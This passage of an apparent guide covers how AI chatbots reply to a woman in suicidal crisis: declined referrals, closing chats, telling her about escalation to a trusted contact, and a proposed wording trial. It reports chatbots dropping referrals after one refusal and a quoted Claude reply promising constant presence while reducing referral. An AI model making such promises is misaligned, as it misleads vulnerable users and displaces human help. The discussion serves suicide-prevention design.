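Suppose she writes that she hasn't hurt herself and doesn't expect to tonight, but can't stop thinking about it. The chatbot now has time to help with the landlord's notice. It can suggest that she put out of reach anything she has thought of using, without naming it. Momtazian and McCarthy cite a review that found that limiting access to a chosen means greatly reduces the risk of suicide (correlations). The chatbot can also ask whether there is someone she could see tomorrow. Mental health advocates interviewed for *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* favoured small steps like this for people who aren't ready to ring anyone (interviews).

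She may well reply that she would rather keep talking to the chatbot than call 988. Chatbots handle this reply badly. In the test of 17 chatbots, eight usually stopped recommending outside help after the user declined it once. In 27% of all the conversations, the chatbot still recommended it after the tenth refusal. The chatbots urged the user to get help in 8,818 replies, but asked what was stopping them in only 2% of those.

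The chatbot could ask, "What puts you off calling?" If she is afraid that the police will come, it shouldn't dismiss the fear or promise that they won't. It could write: "Most calls don't lead to that, but the people who answer can send someone without your agreement if they think you're about to die and can't find another way to keep you safe." Crisis Text Line's *Your Safety is Our Highest Priority* gives texters much the same explanation in advance, and reports that the organization contacts emergency services in under 1% of conversations.

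The best test of responding to people's reasons for not seeking help had a mixed result. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (2024), Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues recruited 1,222 visitors to a Dutch helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts and were not very likely to contact the helpline. Everyone chose a reason for not wanting to talk, most often that their problems weren't serious enough. Half then got a short message responding to that reason, with quotations from counsellors and someone who had sought help, while the other half got general advice.

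Of the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those with the tailored message followed the link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the others. The difference could easily be chance, and the true effect could be anywhere from about nine percentage points worse to four better. People who had read the tailored message rated themselves slightly more likely to make contact later (2.78 against 2.55 on a five-point scale). So trials support asking about barriers as a way to change people's intentions, but don't yet show that it changes their behaviour. A chatbot could do better than a fixed message because it can respond to her next objection, but it could also do worse because she may prefer to stay and discuss that objection.

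If she still says no, the chatbot shouldn't repeat the number in every message. Nightline volunteers offer help again every 15 to 20 minutes, partly because many people who survive a suicide attempt had been considering it for less than an hour. A chatbot conversation can stop and start, so it makes more sense to repeat the offer when something changes, such as when she mentions a plan or comes back after a long silence (judgement).

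Now suppose she answers that she has already done something to end her life. The reply should lose almost everything that made the earlier one good:

> "Call 911 now. Tell them what you've done and where you are. I can't call for you. Unlock the door if you can. Is anyone with you?"

The chatbot can address the eviction and explain its refusal later. Momtazian and McCarthy advise volunteers to ask callers who can ring the emergency services themselves to do so, because callers can give the operator the details faster (judgement). If she stops replying, the chatbot can't find out why, so it needs to put the most important instruction first.

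### Whether to close the chat

Three kinds of user might bring a chatbot to the point of ending a conversation, and they need different treatment.

| The user | End the chat? | What the chatbot writes | What stays available, and how to return | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks to stop | Let them go at once, but don't lock the chat if there has been any sign of risk | "Of course. You can reopen this chat whenever you like, and 988 is open all night." | Everything, in the same chat | Trials of clingy goodbyes, judgement on locking |
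| Is persistently abusive, with no sign of risk | Yes, after a safety question and one clear warning | "If your next message is another threat, I'll close this chat. You can start a new one straight away." | Other chats, a new chat, feedback and crisis contacts | Judgement |
| Is abusive and may be at risk | No | "You can swear at me. I still won't answer that question. Have you hurt yourself tonight?" | The same chat and all crisis contacts | Judgement |

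When the woman says she wants to stop, she might only mean that she is going to bed. A plain goodbye with one line about 988 is enough. That line shouldn't require an answer, because experiments on companion apps found that pressing people for a reply kept them in chats they had chosen to leave. If someone explicitly asks to close a chat for good, the chatbot should ask them to confirm, as Claude does in Anthropic's example. But for someone who has talked about suicide, locking the chat has no benefit over closing the window, and she might want to return to the conversation at three in the morning.

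The abusive user with no sign of risk could be a man who asked for help with a parking fine and has spent an hour sending threats. The chatbot should try to return to the fine, then ask directly whether he is having thoughts of suicide, as a crisis counsellor would before hanging up. If he says no and keeps sending threats, it should warn him and then follow through on the warning. If he ignores the question, it should judge his risk from his earlier messages. If he mentions wanting to die at any point, the bottom row of the table applies.

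The closing notice should give the company's real reason. If the company closes abusive chats mainly for the model's possible welfare, as Anthropic does, it would be false to tell users that the chat was closed for their own good. No published study seems to have tested how to word these warnings, so the version in the table is only a starting point.

After a third refusal, the woman might become abusive, calling the chatbot useless and writing that the company will be glad when she's dead. Anthropic's exception for users at imminent risk should keep the chat open, and a company without such a rule should adopt one. The chatbot should stop asking her to say more about a refusal that won't change, because of the frustration effect. Its replies can get shorter while it keeps checking whether she is safe.

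One of the users whom Tang and colleagues interviewed suggested a "listening mode" for moments like this. The user could keep writing, and the chatbot would say that it would no longer reply in its usual voice. This would be kinder than closing the chat, as long as the system still checked her messages for immediate danger. Nobody seems to have tried it with people in crisis, and some might find writing to a chatbot that stays silent worse than having the chat closed.

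Some people will say they are suicidal to stop the chatbot from ending the conversation. Unlike a busy crisis line, a chatbot can usually treat such statements as true without making other people wait (judgement).

Sometimes the product forces an ending, such as when a chat reaches its maximum length. The chatbot should warn her while she still has a few messages left, repeat the crisis contacts and offer to carry a short summary into a new chat so she doesn't have to explain everything again (judgement).

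### Telling her who else will know

Suppose she now writes that she is going to end her life tonight. Months ago, she named her sister under a scheme like OpenAI's Trusted Contact. The chatbot could reply:

> "You've said you're going to end your life tonight. Staff may read this chat and tell your sister that you need help. They won't show her what you wrote. You can call her first, and I can help you start. I can't see where you are or send an ambulance. If you're about to hurt yourself, call 911."

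"May" is the right word because a human reviewer has yet to decide. Whether to tell her at all is a matter of judgement, but services that deal with suicidal people broadly agree that they should be told. *FOI248 Response Document 8 Desk Aide*, a British government guide for staff who answer the phone, says they don't need a caller's consent to contact the emergency services but should explain what is happening and why.

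The sister will probably find out either way, but the woman can still choose who tells her. One clinician interviewed for Tang and colleagues' study would ask which of two crisis services the person was more likely to use, to remind them that they can still choose. Correlational research on perceived coercion in psychiatric admission also supports giving people some part in the decision.

Most chatbots have no trusted-contact scheme, so the most important sentence is "I can't contact anyone for you." Without it, a person may believe that her message has raised an alarm and wait for help that isn't coming (judgement). Momtazian and McCarthy recommend something similar for emails from suicidal students, because volunteers can't call for help for someone who has only emailed.

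Some services let people control whether an escalation can happen. Under one version of the Nightline policy, a volunteer tells callers that Nightline will call the emergency services if they say where they are, and that they can choose whether to give their location. Self Injury Support, a British service for women and girls, has a similar rule and can't trace calls. A chatbot company could honestly tell the user that she controls whether anyone can find her only if it had no other way to locate her, and it may already have her billing address.

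If staff do call the emergency services, the chatbot shouldn't tell her an ambulance is on its way, because police may come instead and sometimes nobody reaches the person. At a New York crisis centre described in the 2010 policy paper, emergency services failed to see or transport nearly a third of the callers the centre had requested help for. The chatbot could write: "Staff have asked the emergency services to come to you. I don't know who will come or how long it will take. Keep talking to me if you can." Someone at the company should then check that help arrived, as 988 Lifeline requires of its centres (judgement).

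### When telling her could make things worse

Services disagree about whether they may intervene without telling the person. Self Injury Support promises always to tell people when it contacts the emergency services. Nightline's template lets volunteers say nothing if they reasonably believe that telling the caller would cause "further distress or risk of harm". An older accreditation standard quoted in the 2010 policy paper allows intervention without the person's knowledge when other options have failed.

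The exception for distress is too broad for a chatbot company, because almost anyone would be distressed to hear that the police were coming. A better rule would allow secrecy only when something specific in the conversation suggests that telling her would increase the danger. She might have written that she would act at once if anyone came to the door. Or telling her might endanger someone else, such as a friend who reported her to the company and is afraid of her.

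A trained person should make that decision and write down the reason. The chat should stay open, and the chatbot must not lie if she asks whether anyone is coming. One solution is not to tell the model what the reviewer decided. It could then truthfully write, "Staff can act if they think you might die. I don't know what they've decided." She may still guess, so the decision may not stay secret.

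Afterwards, the company should tell her who contacted whom, what they passed on, why nobody told her and how to complain. 988 Lifeline wants a supervisor to review every request for emergency services, ideally within 72 hours. Its checklist includes whether staff tried to include the person's wishes, tried every alternative and asked for consent. I think a chatbot company could adopt nearly all of this checklist.

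### Common failures

| Failure | Example | A better version | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false reason | "I don't have any information about that." | "I won't answer that, because it could help you die." | Judgement |
| A promise the system can't keep | "I'll always be here for you." | "You can come back to this chat." | Judgement |
| Repeated apology | "I'm so sorry. I'm really sorry, but I can't." | One plain refusal, then the next question | Judgement |
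| A lecture | "Suicide is never the answer. Think of your family." | "What has today been like?" | Interviews |
| A phone number with nothing else | "Please call 988." | "Would you rather call or text 988? I can help you start." | Interviews |

Well-meaning replies can easily include a false promise. In one test conversation, the scripted user turned down crisis lines and asked to keep talking. Claude Opus 5 answered, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It also rightly asked about the user's safety, but an outage or a usage limit could break the promise within minutes. Across the 17 chatbots, those that stopped suggesting outside help sooner more often presented themselves as the user's support. A promise of constant company may therefore replace a referral.

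The evidence against repeated apologies is the weakest. They take up space in a reply that has to be short, and they may make her feel she should reassure the chatbot, as some companion app users felt before they left.

According to the 2010 policy paper, suicidal people may hide their feelings or defend them when helpers talk only about reasons for living. Suicide intervention trainers instead teach helpers to listen to the reasons for dying, because they believe people will then start to mention reasons for living themselves.

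The evidence against giving only a phone number is more direct. None of the 53 people surveyed for *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* reported contacting a helpline after talking to a chatbot in a crisis, even when it kept suggesting one. One person grew frustrated with the suggestions and went to sleep. Yet 20% of the group sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer, so the group wasn't refusing all human help. Only four of the 53 had turned to the chatbot with active suicidal thoughts, and people who already prefer helplines were less likely to be in the survey. The survey is a good reason to offer more than a helpline number, but it doesn't justify leaving the number out.

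### A trial of the wording

A company could test the six-line refusal against its current one. When participants asked for information they could use to harm themselves, half would get the six-line refusal and half would get the current one. The company should assign versions by person rather than by message, so that each participant always gets the same one.

The main outcome would be contact with a crisis line within 24 hours. The Dutch researchers could count only clicks on a link, because the helpline is anonymous and they couldn't follow anyone up. A chatbot company could give each group its own link to the same helpline, which would report how many people in each group got through, without names or transcripts. This count would miss anyone who dialled the number by hand. The woman would also count as a failure if she rang her sister instead, so the company should ask participants the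 next day whether they had talked to anyone else.

The number of people required depends on the size of the difference the trial needs to detect. Suppose 10% of users contact the helpline after the existing refusal and the company wants to detect a rise to 12%. The usual formula for the number in each group is:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.10 and *p*₂ is 0.12. Setting *z*₁ at 1.96 gives a 5% risk of a false alarm when the two versions work equally well. Setting *z*₂ at 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The arithmetic is:

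- (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84
- 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1956
- (0.12 − 0.10)² = 0.0004
- *n* = 7.84 × 0.1956 ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 3,834

The trial therefore needs about 3,800 people in each group, or 7,700 altogether, if the helpline's counts cover everyone. If the outcome came from a questionnaire and 37% of people dropped out, as in the Dutch trial, the company would need to recruit about 6,100 per group. Detecting a rise to only 11% would take about 14,700 per group even without dropouts, because halving the difference nearly quadruples the number of people needed.

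The Dutch trial shows that researchers can randomly assign messages to people with severe suicidal thoughts and still protect them. An ethics committee reviewed the trial, participants gave consent, and the researchers collected no identifying information. Both groups could reach the helpline at the end. People who already seemed likely to call skipped the experiment and went straight to the helpline's contact details.

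A chatbot trial should have these protections and several more (judgement). The company should ask adults for consent when they are calm, long before any crisis, and let them leave the trial at any time. Both versions must withhold the dangerous information and include the crisis line. Anyone who reports immediate danger should leave the experiment at once and get the emergency reply.

People who have been suicidal should help to write the wording and the consent form. The company should start with a small pilot in which trained staff read every trial conversation the same day. An independent board with the power to stop the trial should see each group's results as they come in, including emergencies and next-day reports of self-harm. Even 7,700 people would be far too few to show whether either version prevents deaths, so the board should be ready to act on warning signs well before they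 are statistically significant.
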